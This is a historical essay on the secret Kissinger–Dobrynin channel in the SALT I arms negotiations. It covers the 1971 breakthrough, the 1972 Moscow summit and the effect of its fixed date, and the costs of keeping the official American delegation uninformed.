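In the first week of January, Kissinger was in California with Nixon. The Office of the Historian's *A Key Point in Our Relationship* quotes the memoirs of William Hyland, a member of Kissinger's staff. Hyland remembered Kissinger planning to take the Berlin negotiations into the channel and seek a breakthrough on SALT, while signaling to China that Washington was ready to move. Moscow had just called Dobrynin home for consultations, and he delayed his departure by a day to see Kissinger.

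Kissinger and Dobrynin met at the Soviet embassy on 9 January. According to the U.S. State Department's published record, Kissinger said that Nixon would accept a separate ABM agreement if both sides kept negotiating about offensive weapons and started no new land-based missiles during those negotiations. He had no specific proposal on submarines, which later caused a good deal of trouble. He said that if Moscow agreed, he and Dobrynin could settle the basic issues in February, the two governments could exchange letters, and the delegations in Vienna could work out the rest.

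This was a real change in the American position. Washington had wanted one comprehensive agreement, but Kissinger was now offering a formal treaty on defences with only a temporary freeze on offence. In Dobrynin's account, Kissinger told him that because of the 1972 election, "all that realistically remains is just 1971". Burr notes that this remark is missing from Kissinger's account. A formal delegation would have been unlikely to tell the other side how little time its president had.

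The American record of the offer exists in two versions, which differ on how long the freeze would last. In the full memorandum, it would last "during the period of these negotiations". In the extract on SALT that Kissinger's staff prepared, which the U.S. State Department has also published, it would last until the two sides had formally agreed to limit offensive weapons. Under the first wording, Moscow could have ended the freeze by walking out of the talks.

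### Moscow's first replies

Dobrynin returned with an answer on 23 January, in a meeting that Kissinger thought was "perhaps the most significant" they had yet held, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Dobrynin said that Moscow had made no final decision but that there was "considerable sympathy" for the approach. According to the U.S. State Department's record, he then asked whether the freeze would cover the quality of missiles or only their number. Kissinger said it would cover only the number, because nobody could verify quality. Dobrynin also asked which ABM systems each side would keep. Kissinger was open to none, to one around each capital, or to three American sites and the existing one at Moscow. Dobrynin said Soviet political leaders found the capitals easiest, while the military had begun to look favorably on the third option. He also raised American aircraft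 based near Soviet territory, and Kissinger suggested a tacit arrangement about them.

On 4 February Dobrynin reported that the Politburo had agreed to discuss a formal agreement on defensive weapons and a "tacit freeze" on offensive ones. It had taken less than four weeks to get that far. At the same meeting he presented a Soviet protest about the invasion of Laos, which South Vietnamese troops were about to launch with American air support. According to the U.S. State Department's record, Kissinger thought the protest "very mild", and neither man let it interrupt their discussion of SALT.

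### The draft letters

Kissinger assumed that the main point was settled and only the letters remained. On 22 February he gave Dobrynin a draft letter from Nixon to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier. According to the U.S. State Department's memorandum, Dobrynin read it carefully and objected to some of the dates. He saw no need to ban new construction from April, since nothing begun after that could be finished before the final cut-off. He hoped to have everything "well wrapped up" by 15 March, when the delegations would meet again.

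Moscow then went back to its old position. On 10 March, according to the U.S. State Department, Dobrynin pressed Smith, who knew nothing about the channel, for an ABM-only agreement. Two days later he gave Kissinger a Soviet draft that proposed much the same thing. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Nixon that the draft made no concession on an early freeze. He and Dobrynin then tried shorter texts, dropping one date or number after another, until on 16 March they had a joint draft that both could send to their governments. Moscow replied ten days later in a note that the Office of the Historian's *Transcript of a Telephone Conversation* reproduces.

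| Text | Missile defence | Offensive weapons | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| American draft, 22 February | Moscow's existing system; three Safeguard sites | No new ICBM launchers begun after 1 April 1971 or completed after 1 January 1972 | Freeze accompanies the ABM agreement |
| Soviet draft, 12 March | Each side defends its capital | Readiness "in principle" to discuss a freeze | ABM agreement first |
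| Joint draft, 16 March | For the delegations to settle | Freeze at the level of a date to be agreed; replacements only of the same category | Freeze accompanies the ABM agreement |
| Soviet note, 26 March | Separate agreement "on equal terms" | Freeze acceptable in principle | Details after the ABM agreement |
| Public statement, 20 May | Agreement to be worked out, with effort concentrated on it "this year" | "Certain measures" | "Together with" the ABM agreement |

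Kissinger intended the joint draft's rule about categories to stop Moscow from replacing old ICBMs with SS-9s. He was less worried about the missing dates. He told Nixon that the earlier drafts had made clear to Moscow that Washington might abandon the ABM agreement if no offensive agreement followed. That understanding was unwritten, so it depended on the memory of the people who shared it.

The talks then paused for the Soviet Party Congress, from 30 March to 9 April. Dobrynin was in Moscow for much of this time, and the recordings show Nixon and Kissinger guessing at what was happening there. Nixon imagined civilians who wanted better relations arguing with generals who didn't want arms control. Kissinger stayed mostly confident but also planned for failure, telling Nixon that if the talks failed they would "have to go hard on them". In late April he reported that Moscow had accepted the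 outline, which combined an ABM treaty of indefinite duration with an interim halt in the deployment of offensive weapons.

### "Simultaneously"

The remaining question, which Moscow had reopened in its note of 26 March, was when the two sides would finish discussing the freeze. Kissinger had written his own version in the margin, in which they would do so "simultaneously" with the ABM agreement. If the delegations completed an ABM treaty while the freeze was still a vague promise, Congress would have little reason to keep paying for Safeguard, and the Soviet Union could keep building missiles.

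Early in May the formal talks interfered with the secret channel. At dinner on the 4th the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, suggested to Smith that an ABM agreement might be paired with some restraint on ICBMs. The following Sunday Semenov spent five hours on a boat telling him more. Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on 11 May to complain that the proposal was close to his own private offer, which Smith had never heard of. According to the transcript in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Kissinger warned that Nixon would take it as a personal affront. He also saw that he could not tell his colleagues to ignore Semenov without revealing the secret channel.

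Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority and was famous in Moscow for being able to talk for five hours about anything. He also said that Moscow had told Semenov not to talk and, a little later, that the Soviet delegation knew nothing about the private exchanges. These statements don't fit together well. Semenov had already let slip to Smith in 1970 that the channel was discussing a summit. Semenov may have been acting on his own, or Moscow may have been testing whether it could get better terms from Smith.

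Kissinger and Dobrynin met again on 12 and 13 May. The new Soviet text no longer confined ABMs to the capitals, which left Safeguard possible, but it provided only that the freeze would be "discussed". Kissinger wanted "elaborated" or "worked on", and asked for the word "simultaneously" in Kosygin's letter. Dobrynin said the letter already implied it, and that going back to the Politburo would take two weeks and cause bad feeling. He suggested an oral note instead, recording that Moscow had no doubt about "the simultaneity of coming to a conclusion".

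Kissinger advised Nixon to accept, and Nixon did so unhappily. Kissinger needed the two negotiations to run side by side, but the assurance covered only when the agreements would be finished. The delegations could negotiate the whole ABM treaty before turning to the freeze and still honor the assurance by signing both on the same day.

Dobrynin told Kissinger that in nine years he had never known his whole government to work on every sentence like this. The two men spent part of one telephone call discussing where to put the words "this year" in the public statement. They used the placement Dobrynin wanted, saying the two governments would "concentrate this year on working out" an ABM agreement, so that "this year" applied to the effort rather than the result.

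### What was settled on 20 May

Nixon told Smith, Rogers and the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, only at the last moment, directly or through Kissinger. At noon on 20 May he read the joint statement on television while Moscow released it in Russian. In *Remarks Announcing an Agreement on Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, Nixon (1971) credited "negotiations involving the highest level of both governments" but did not mention any channel. The next day he went further than the statement, which had used only the phrase "together with". Haldeman noted that Nixon wanted his staff to "pound home" several points, including that the plan provided for "simultaneous agreements" on both kinds of weapon.

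The two governments had agreed in outline to a lasting ABM agreement and a temporary limit on offensive weapons, and neither would sign the first without the second. This was a clear advance on December, when Moscow had offered no limits on offensive weapons until later. Nixon had kept the Safeguard ABM system available to trade, and had conceded that a full treaty on offensive weapons could wait.

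The delegations still had to decide almost everything else, including how many ABM sites each side could have and where, when the freeze would begin and end, which weapons it covered, and how far each side could modernise the missiles it kept. Laird noticed that the private letters promised a "treaty" on ABMs but only an "agreement" on offence, which seemed to favour Moscow. Kissinger suggested replying that the formal negotiations would take care of such details.

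### Back to ABMs first

The dispute over whether to negotiate ABMs before offensive weapons returned within days. The Russian version of the statement used "treaty" where the English had "agreement", and Dobrynin had to issue a press release confirming the English text. The Associated Press reported from Moscow that the talks would have two stages, first on ABMs and then on offensive weapons. Kissinger heard that officials in Washington were telling journalists something similar, so Nixon met the American delegation on 21 May and instructed it to negotiate on both together.

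The Soviet delegates in Vienna then proposed to finish negotiating the ABM agreement before turning to the freeze, and to conclude the two together. Kissinger saw this as an obvious attempt to separate them. On 27 May he told Nixon that he had pressed Dobrynin hard about it and had ordered Kenneth Rush, the American ambassador in Bonn, to slow the Berlin talks until Moscow gave way.

The Soviet proposal may well have been a ploy, but it was consistent with the public statement and with Dobrynin's oral assurance. When the delegations met again in Helsinki on 8 July, they were still arguing about whether to negotiate in parallel or in sequence, and Garrity and Mahan conclude that the two governments disagreed about what the channel had decided. This is hard to reconcile with Kissinger's later claim that he and Dobrynin, although they took their own notes, never misunderstood each other over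 details. Turning the statement into signed agreements took almost another year.

### What moved Moscow

In their introduction to the documents, U.S. State Department historians judge that the channel was "key to making progress" on the hardest problems between the two countries. Smith was less impressed in his memoirs. Kissinger had told the press that Moscow had finally accepted the principle of linking offence and defence. Smith replied that Moscow had insisted on that principle from the start and had only partly abandoned it late in 1970. If he was right, the channel mostly reversed a change the Soviets had made a few months earlier.

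Smith had a motive to belittle a deal made behind his back, but his dates are plausible, since Moscow's formal ABM-only proposal came in December. Semenov's hints in May also suggest that the delegations could have reached something similar. But they might not have done so on their own, because Moscow was by then responding to an American offer that Smith had never had permission to make. The new offer broke the deadlock, and the channel let Nixon make it without first persuading his own departments.

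Linkage is harder to test. Of the issues that Nixon and Kissinger tied to SALT, Berlin mattered most to Moscow. The four powers that had occupied the city after the war were negotiating over Western access to it, and the West German parliament would not ratify Chancellor Willy Brandt's treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland until the four powers agreed. Kissinger thought this gave him leverage over Moscow, and in April he was ready to delay the Berlin talks even if that brought Brandt down. The U.S. State Department's collection lists several documents about "slowdown instructions".

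Berlin probably helped keep the Soviet leaders interested in the channel, but there is less sign that it won particular concessions on SALT. The Politburo accepted the principle of a freeze in early February, when Kissinger was being helpful about Berlin, and the slowdown he ordered in late May had not changed the Soviet position on sequence by July. Moscow also used the linkage in reverse, making a summit depend on progress over Berlin. In his February cable, which Burr summarises, Dobrynin wrote that Nixon's chief aim was a summit with a SALT agreement in hand, so Nixon could not be too obstructive over Berlin without putting the summit at risk.

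The prospect of a summit gave both sides a reason to finish. "If we get SALT, we'll get the summit," Nixon told Kissinger in April. But the May agreement came without a summit, and the governments did not announce one until October. The prospect seems to have given leverage mainly over Nixon.

Kissinger made his largest claims about China. "We can whipsaw the two of them", he told Nixon on 20 April, if they played it boldly. Relations with Beijing were visibly warming by then, which may have made Moscow keener to show that it could do business with Washington too. But Kissinger did not make his secret trip to Beijing until July, seven weeks after the SALT announcement. The trip cannot have produced a bargain that the Politburo had accepted in outline in April, though Kissinger credits it with speeding up the summit and other Soviet–American business afterwards. Dobrynin's published reports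 from before the trip mention China less often than Kissinger's do. This may mean little, because Kissinger suspected that the ambassador had a separate line to Moscow for reporting on China.

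## The 1972 Moscow summit and the effect of a fixed date

The May 1971 statement left nearly all the numbers to later negotiation, and by the following spring the delegations still had no agreement. In August 1971, however, Kissinger and Dobrynin had fixed 22 May 1972 as the date for Nixon's arrival in Moscow. According to the Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), a secret history by State Department historians, Kissinger agreed in February to "gear the conversations" on SALT to an agreement at the summit.

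### Kissinger's secret trip in April

Kissinger had made no specific proposal on submarines in January 1971, and a year later they were the largest gap. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year. The United States had 41 and could not launch a new type until late in the decade. Kissinger first suggested 41 for each side. In mid-March he told Dobrynin that Moscow might have somewhere in the mid-fifties if it scrapped old land-based missiles in exchange. Dobrynin could not see why Washington wanted such an unequal bargain and said, "There must be some angle." Kissinger replied that there was none, only serious concern about submarines.

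North Vietnam then launched a major offensive in the South, and Nixon sent Kissinger to Moscow from 20 to 24 April, mainly to discuss the war. Soviet leaders had been asking for a secret visit to match his trip to Beijing. They received him in a guest house on Vorobyevskii Road, according to the source notes in the Office of the Historian's *Kissinger's Secret Trip to Moscow and Aftermath, April 19–May 17, 1972*. Nixon cabled him several times, telling him not to take up other business if the Vietnam talks went badly, but Kissinger discussed SALT even though they did.

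Brezhnev agreed to a five-year freeze on offensive weapons, though his government had first proposed 18 months. He also proposed limiting the Soviet Union to 950 missile launchers on 62 submarines and the United States to 656 on 41. On missile defence, he repeated a formula already under discussion in Helsinki, which allowed each side one site to protect its capital and another to protect a missile field.

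Nixon was angry with Kissinger but accepted the results. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also accepted them once the Navy was promised faster work on its new Trident submarine. Rogers feared that unequal numbers would look bad. Smith wanted to bargain for better numbers first, but Nixon refused to leave room for that in his reply.

The summit nearly fell through. On 8 May Nixon announced that he was resuming the bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong and mining Haiphong harbour. Kissinger had expected Moscow to cancel in response to heavier bombing and had proposed that Washington cancel first. John Connally, the treasury secretary, talked him and Nixon out of it, arguing that Nixon would take the blame at home as well as abroad. Three days after the announcement, the Soviet trade minister indicated to Nixon that the meeting was still on. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat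 who later defected, wrote that his leaders never seriously considered cancelling. According to the Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018), Brezhnev had given Kissinger one reason in April, saying that calling off the meeting would be "quite a big gift to the Chinese".

### What was still open on 22 May

When Nixon arrived in Moscow, the only number missing from the ABM Treaty was the minimum distance between each side's two ABM sites. The Interim Agreement on offensive weapons needed much more work.

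The ceiling of 950 Soviet submarine launchers mattered less than the baseline, the number Moscow could have before it had to start scrapping old missiles to add new ones. On 17 May Kissinger (1972) wired Smith the text of new Soviet instructions, which set the baseline at 48 modern submarines, operational or under construction, or 768 launchers at 16 tubes each. The Americans thought the true figure was 41 to 43 submarines. The Soviet Union would have to scrap 182 old missiles to reach 950 from a baseline of 768, and 210 from a baseline of 740, which became the American figure.

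The two sides also disagreed about which submarines to count. The Soviet Union had older boats with three missiles each, which the Americans called H-class (nuclear-powered) and G-class (diesel). The Americans wanted these missiles counted in the baseline because each one would use up part of the Soviet Union's free allowance.

The delegations had agreed that neither side would convert launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones, and that modernisation would not involve a "significant" increase in size, but they had not defined "heavy" or "significant". The United States cared about both limits because a larger missile can carry more warheads.

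### From the Kremlin to Helsinki and back

Nixon and Kissinger negotiated in the Kremlin while Smith's delegation stayed in Helsinki, partly because Nixon still did not want Smith to get much credit. Anything the leaders agreed on had to go by cable to Helsinki, where the delegations turned it into treaty language.

The arrangement caused trouble on the first full day, 23 May. Nixon wanted each side's ABM sites to be at least 1,500 kilometres apart so that they could not combine to defend a wide area. According to the U.S. State Department record, Brezhnev said 1,200 would be fine. When told that Nixon wanted 1,500, he asked, "You mean we should put it in China?" and then agreed. He did not know that the delegations had already compromised on 1,300, which remained the agreed figure.

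Missile size was harder to settle. Brezhnev astonished Kissinger that afternoon by implying that he would accept a freeze on the size of both silos and missiles. Kissinger advised Nixon to refuse, because a freeze might have stopped the United States from fitting MIRVs to its Minuteman missiles. The two men proposed instead that neither silos nor missiles should grow by more than 15 per cent, and Brezhnev seemed content. When the news reached Helsinki, Smith's military adviser saw at once that this formula would also halt the new Minuteman III. Smith suggested measuring the 15 per cent from the largest light missile on either side, the Soviet SS-11, which left the Americans ample room. The Politburo then met, and at 1.15 a.m. on the 24th Gromyko gave Kissinger papers that withdrew everything Brezhnev had offered and returned to the Helsinki wording, which covered only silos and contained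 no percentage.

The next day Kissinger accepted Soviet wording that barred any increase in silo size, but Gromyko then presented a looser version as a favour. Kissinger, who had just secured agreement to the stricter wording throughout his own government, replied, "No, we don't want your concession," according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*. When he asked again for a limit of 10 to 15 per cent, Leonid Smirnov, the Soviet deputy premier handling the technical questions, asked what they would do about a silo that grew by 15½ per cent.

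Kissinger tried to show the Soviets that he had little room to make concessions on submarines. A leak on 24 May had alarmed two influential senators, Barry Goldwater and Henry Jackson. On 25 May Kissinger showed Dobrynin a secret cable he had sent to Washington and the reply. In the reply, Moorer, Richard Helms of the CIA and Kenneth Rush, the deputy defence secretary, insisted that the 950 limit cover missiles on every type of submarine, including the G-class, and recommended delay if it did not. Smirnov answered that the Soviet military criticised him more than the Pentagon criticised Kissinger, and promised to bring more cables of his own next time.

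At half past six, with Nixon due at the Bolshoi for *Swan Lake*, Smirnov mentioned that the Soviet figure of 740 already included all nuclear-powered submarines. Kissinger later admitted that he and the delegation had not realized this covered the H-class boats and their thirty missiles. To deploy 950 modern launchers, Moscow would now have to scrap those thirty old launchers and 210 others, or 240 in all.

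Only the diesel boats remained unresolved when the meeting resumed at 11.30 p.m. Kissinger proposed to leave them out of the count unless Moscow put modern missiles on them. He had telephoned Smith for advice that evening. Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Head of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Delegation*, replied that he was not "sufficiently clued in" to advise categorically, recommended holding firm for the night, and outlined much the same compromise as a fallback. His cable left Helsinki at 20.55 Greenwich time (11.55 p.m. in Moscow), 25 minutes after the session had resumed. Smith then had second thoughts and cabled that the Soviets would be getting a "free ride". Kissinger replied sharply that the dispute concerned sixty short-range missiles on boats that had to surface to fire, less than 3 per cent of the Soviet force.

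The meeting broke up at 12.32 a.m. without agreement. Kissinger said he had no more concessions to make, and both sides accepted that the signing, planned for that Friday evening, would have to wait until Sunday. Later that morning the Soviets accepted the American position on both silos and diesel boats, and insisted on signing the same evening. The delegations finished the text on their way to Moscow. Nixon and Brezhnev signed on schedule on 26 May, but the documents contained errors, so they signed corrected copies in private the next day.

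The two sides had not agreed on a definition of a heavy missile, so the American delegation could only record its own in a unilateral statement. Brezhnev had objected to such statements on 23 May because they would make it look as if there were one agreement in Moscow and another in Washington. The percentage limit on enlarging silos was also outside the main text. After the signing, according to the U.S. State Department, Kissinger had to ask Gromyko whether he could tell Congress that "significantly" meant 10 to 15 per cent, and Gromyko said it was up to him.

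### What the agreements allowed

The ABM Treaty had no expiry date, though either side could withdraw on six months' notice if it judged its supreme interests to be in danger. The Interim Agreement lasted five years.

| Weapon | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ABM sites | Two, with up to 100 interceptors each | Two, with up to 100 interceptors each |
| ICBM launchers | Frozen at 1,054 | Frozen at an estimated 1,618 |
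| Submarine launchers before any scrapping | 656 | 740 |
| Highest number of submarine launchers | 710 on 44 submarines | 950 on 62 submarines |
| MIRVs and long-range bombers | No limit | No limit |

Nixon also promised Brezhnev privately that he would not use the right to build three more submarines, so the real American ceiling was 41.

White House staff expected critics to complain that the agreement ratified "not parity but Soviet superiority". The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), written for the summit, recommended comparing the terms with what would happen without an agreement. The freeze did not stop any program the United States had under way, and it did not limit the American leads in MIRVs and in bombers, with about 450 B-52s to 190 Soviet heavy bombers. The notes estimated that without an agreement Moscow could have 80 to 85 modern missile submarines within five years. Many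 analysts later thought such projections were too high.

### How a date moves governments

An official who dislikes a concession can object indefinitely when talks have no deadline. A summit date forces the leader to sign by a certain day or explain why not, and anyone still objecting may be blamed if there is no agreement. Nixon issued three of the seventeen SALT I decision memoranda in the three weeks before the 1972 summit, judging by the Office of the Historian's document list. The Politburo reconsidered Brezhnev's position on missile size within hours, and the American Navy settled for faster work on Trident.

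A fixed date also encourages negotiators to hold back. If a concession will be worth more on the last night, they have little reason to make it a month early. Smith thought that once governments had agreed on a summit, they were unlikely to finish a major related negotiation before the summit itself.

Who gains from a fixed date depends on what each side would lose by missing it. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two rational bargainers would choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains over failure. Suppose A and B have 10 units to divide, and if they miss the date, A loses 4 units and B loses 1. If A receives *x*, its gain over failure is *x* + 4. B receives 10 − *x*, so its gain is 11 − *x*. The product (*x* + 4)(11 − *x*) is largest when *x* = 3.5, so A gets 3.5 units and B gets 6.5. Each ends up 7.5 units better off than if they had failed.

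An even split would give a product of 54, compared with 56.25 for this division. Each extra unit that A would lose from failure moves half a unit to B. If both sides lost 4 by missing the date, they would divide the 10 equally. A date that hurts both sides equally therefore adds urgency without changing the terms.

It is not obvious which side was A in 1972. Smith thought the pressure fell more on the visitor, especially one facing an election within six months. On 23 May Nixon asked which day the SALT signing was scheduled for, which the State Department historians took to imply that he meant to sign whatever happened. But Brezhnev had his own reasons to fear a failed summit, including China, and the Soviets gave way on the last morning. Kissinger later denied that a self-imposed deadline had hurried him, and wrote that "we used Brezhnev's own deadline to bring pressure on the Soviets".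 His readiness to wait until Sunday probably helped. The threat carried little risk, since a two-day delay would have embarrassed Nixon somewhat but would not have wrecked the summit.

### Deadlines in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that a deadline can shift the terms, though by less than theory predicts. In *Bargaining under a deadline*, Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003) had 96 people, mostly students in Boston, divide 25 tokens worth five cents each. A proposer made an offer, and if the responder rejected it, the proposer had to either offer at least one more token or end the game with nothing for either player. Each person kept the same role for 25 games, each with a randomly chosen partner.

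Without a deadline, a responder who cared only about money should keep refusing until the offer reached 24 tokens. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and make a final offer of a single token. Accepted offers averaged 13.34 tokens with no deadline, 11.48 with a three-minute limit and 10.52 with a one-minute limit. The deadline therefore helped the proposer, who could make the last offer, but a sense of fairness seems to have kept the split fairly close to even.

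Deadlines also produced more failures. The players reached agreement in 87 per cent of games without a deadline, 80 per cent with a three-minute deadline and 78 per cent with a one-minute deadline. In another version, proposers who failed to agree with one responder could turn to a second. The average accepted offer in that version was 10.60 without a deadline and 8.45 with a three-minute deadline. Nixon and Kissinger hoped to get roughly this advantage from Nixon's visit to Beijing three months before the Moscow summit, although China could not sign a missile treaty in the Soviet Union's place.

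An experiment with 360 students in Turkey found that time pressure had a larger effect on failure to agree. Pairs bargained by online chat over a salary budget, with two competing ideas of a fair split, one equal and one based on past practice. The failure rate was 4.5 per cent for pairs given ten minutes, 31.4 per cent for those given 90 seconds and 38.1 per cent for those given 45 seconds. Time pressure raised the failure rate most among pairs whose first proposals were far apart, but it made little difference to the terms of the agreements that were reached.

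Students dividing small sums have no departments to consult and no Senate to persuade, so the percentages don't carry over to arms talks. But in arms talks too, a fixed date is probably more likely to produce an agreement when the two sides are already close.

### Washington in 1987 and Moscow in 1988

Two later summits fit this pattern. In October 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev refused to set a date for a meeting in Washington unless Reagan gave ground on SDI, then changed his mind within days. The date he accepted left a little over five weeks to finish the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The two governments had already agreed to eliminate the missiles it covered, so they were arguing mainly about inspection. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, settled the last big disputes in Geneva in late November. Reagan and Gorbachev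 signed the treaty on 8 December.

At that summit the two leaders also told their negotiators to try to finish a strategic weapons treaty, START, in time to sign it in Moscow in the first half of 1988. This time the sides were still far apart. They had not agreed how to count cruise missiles on bombers, how to deal with those on ships and submarines, or whether to allow mobile ICBMs, and the Soviet Union still tied the treaty to limits on SDI. In February Reagan said publicly that there was probably too little time. The Moscow summit opened on 29 May and ended without START, which the two countries did not sign until July 1991.

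Failing to finish START in time for the summit did the leaders little harm, because they had other results to show. The Senate had approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 two days before the summit, and Reagan and Gorbachev exchanged the ratification documents in Moscow. They also signed a smaller agreement on giving notice of missile launches. The summit date had therefore still helped to hurry the Senate. In 1972, by contrast, a summit without SALT would have been a failure.

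The tight deadline for the INF Treaty produced a sound agreement, but here too some details remained unsettled. In early May 1988, five months after the signing, Senate leaders postponed the debate because the two governments disagreed about some of the inspection rules, and Shultz and Shevardnadze had to resolve the dispute in Geneva.

### What the deadline cost in 1972

The State Department historians concluded that the confusion in Moscow did not fundamentally alter the SALT agreements. The final ABM distance was the one the delegations had set. No one had expected the Soviets to define a heavy missile, so losing Brezhnev's brief offer to do so left Washington no worse off. The faults that critics later stressed most, the absence of MIRV limits and the Soviet lead in launchers and throw-weight, came from decisions made well before the summit.

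The silo rule is the clearest flaw. Kissinger thought he had limited growth to 15 per cent. But the limit applied to a silo's dimensions, and a silo 15 per cent wider has 32 per cent more volume even if it is no deeper, because volume grows with the square of the width. He knew the Soviets were planning a larger missile, the SS-19, that would fit. The historians blame his grasp of the subject rather than the summit. That seems to understate the summit's part a little, since Smith's adviser had spotted the Minuteman problem immediately and somebody in Helsinki might well have caught this one with a day to look at it.

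Bad drafting also occurred without a deadline. In July 1972, with no summit pending, Kissinger and Dobrynin signed a private clarification of the rule on diesel submarines. Through an oversight, its wording would have allowed Moscow to put a new type of missile on those boats without counting it towards the limit of 950. They had enough time to check the text but did not show it to the SALT delegation.

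The summit date may have mattered more in April, when Nixon accepted Brezhnev's submarine ceilings without trying to improve them. Smith thought the United States might be better off with no submarine freeze than with that one. But Kissinger had offered Moscow a number in the fifties a month earlier, and Washington had no submarine programme of its own to trade until the late 1970s. More time to negotiate would not have changed that, and the Soviet Union would have kept building submarines.

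On 25 May, Moorer, Helms and Rush recommended taking more time if the Soviets would not count the diesel submarines. If Nixon had waited and the Soviets had given in, they would have had to count or scrap another sixty or seventy missiles, nearly all of them obsolete.

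## What it cost to keep the official negotiators in the dark

The dispute over Soviet submarines that nearly delayed the signing in Moscow began sixteen months earlier, with Kissinger's private offer to Dobrynin. According to the U.S. State Department record of 9 January 1971, Kissinger proposed a freeze on land-based missiles and said submarines might need "some special provision", which he left to detailed negotiations. When Dobrynin asked how limits on submarines would work, Kissinger replied that he had no proposal and had mentioned the subject only so that Dobrynin would not feel misled if Washington raised it later.

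### Were submarines in or out?

Dobrynin could reasonably infer that submarines were optional, and later drafts did little to correct that impression. The letter Kissinger gave him on 22 February would have stopped only the construction of "land-based ICBM launchers". In mid-March, as he explained to Nixon, Kissinger widened the freeze to cover Y-class boats, the modern Soviet missile submarines. A day later he accepted Dobrynin's preferred phrase, "strategic offensive weapons", which neither man defined. Kissinger warned Nixon that Moscow might use the phrase to bring in American bombers, but not that it might leave submarines out. By May the public statement promised only "certain measures".

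Gerard Smith later told the Boston broadcaster GBH that Kissinger had offered Dobrynin an agreement with or without submarines. Smith called this a clear signal that Moscow need not worry about them. The January 1972 record is vaguer, but Soviet officials behaved as if Smith were right. *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, a private cable to Smith, records a talk that month in which Dobrynin listed three ways of handling submarines. The first was not to limit them, and he returned to it at the end. In February, according to the Office of the Historian, Dobrynin complained that a freeze would stop a Soviet programme while the Americans tooled up for a new one. In April, Smith (1972) reported in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* that Semenov was still presenting a freeze on land-based ICBMs as a very significant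 offer from a "great land power". Even at the summit, Dobrynin privately asked whether the two sides could drop submarines altogether.

Washington therefore had to make a separate concession to get something it might have demanded as part of the original bargain. It let Moscow have more submarines than the United States. Kissinger improvised parts of this trade. According to the U.S. State Department, he was "thinking out loud" with Dobrynin early in 1972 when he suggested that Moscow might exchange some of its oldest missiles for submarines. Dobrynin asked what total that would allow, and Kissinger said he did not know.

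Smith thought the unequal figures mattered little militarily, because American submarines were better and could stay on patrol longer, but he expected the figures to look bad and wanted to keep them out of the signed text. After the summit he asked the White House for a paper stating exactly what it had agreed on submarines. He sent back the first draft because it contradicted itself, and the White House needed five drafts to produce one he could defend.

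The vagueness of 1971 does not explain the whole imbalance, since Washington had no submarine programme to trade. Nixon and Kissinger were also not keen to limit submarine missiles. In Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012), Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst who read the declassified documents, quotes a tape of 31 March 1972 in which Nixon asked whether they wanted submarine missiles included. "Frankly, I don't think we do," Kissinger answered, but he did not see how they could go against the Joint Chiefs. The 1971 omission further weakened the delegation's already weak bargaining position on these missiles.

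### Crossed lines

Semenov's hints to Smith in May 1971 were more detailed than Kissinger's complaint to Dobrynin about them might suggest. According to a cable Kissinger read out in the call reproduced by the Office of the Historian, Semenov spoke on 4 May from a written brief and on new instructions. Two days later, two of his colleagues privately pressed Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official on the American delegation, for a positive reply. Soviet delegates also indicated that they had deliberately objected to the Americans having four or three ABM sites without mentioning two. After the boat trip, Smith believed he could conclude an ABM agreement and a missile freeze at the same time, along with limits on testing anti-aircraft missiles, which Kissinger had never discussed with Dobrynin.

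If Semenov meant all this, it was at least as good as the oral assurance about timing that Kissinger accepted a few days later. A delegation that knew of the channel could have gone back to Semenov and pressed him for a clear commitment. Instead Kissinger had to ask Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, what Semenov had told Smith. Dobrynin read him a telegram in which Semenov denied everything and said that the freeze would come after the ABM agreement. There was no agreed record of the talk on the boat, so Washington never found out whether Semenov had made Smith an offer or was only philosophizing.

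The White House treated the approach as a scheme against the president. On 6 May Nixon asked Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, why Semenov was telling Smith such things. In a tape quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith*, Haig replied that the Soviets did not want Nixon re-elected, so they wanted to keep him from getting the credit. Neither man seems to have considered that Moscow might be making a concession.

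After Smith learned of the channel, he cabled Kissinger that it was "not only demeaning to the delegation, but dangerous" for one set of negotiators not to know what the other was doing. Kissinger promised to keep him informed. Smith told GBH that if he had been less naive, he would have asked when Kissinger would do so. In October 1971, Smith read on a news ticker that Nixon might negotiate SALT in Moscow, and called Kissinger to say, "I look like a fool with Semenov".

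The White House kept its negotiators in the dark again the following spring. On 30 March 1972 a Soviet delegate, Kishilov, asked Garthoff whether Nixon was saving the submarine question for the summit. Garthoff said no, and Smith asked the White House to confirm this. Sonnenfeldt (1972), in *Smith's Backchannel re President's Press Conference and SLBMs (Tab B)*, drafted a reply for Kissinger saying there could be "absolutely no question" that the Soviet interpretation was wrong, and that Washington wanted the matter settled in Helsinki. The memorandum has the same date as the tape in which Nixon and Kissinger doubted that they wanted submarines limited at all. Three weeks later Kissinger was in Moscow discussing the ceilings with Brezhnev, so Kishilov's guess had been closer to Nixon's intentions than Garthoff's answer.

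### What Moscow knew

It is uncertain how much the Soviet delegation knew. Despite Dobrynin's denials, Arms Control Wonk describes Soviet negotiators as aware of the channel and ready to exploit it. In any case, officials in Moscow could read reports from both sets of talks, while on the American side only a few people in the White House could. Kissinger suspected as early as 11 March 1971 that Dobrynin was "feeling out whether Smith is willing to give more".

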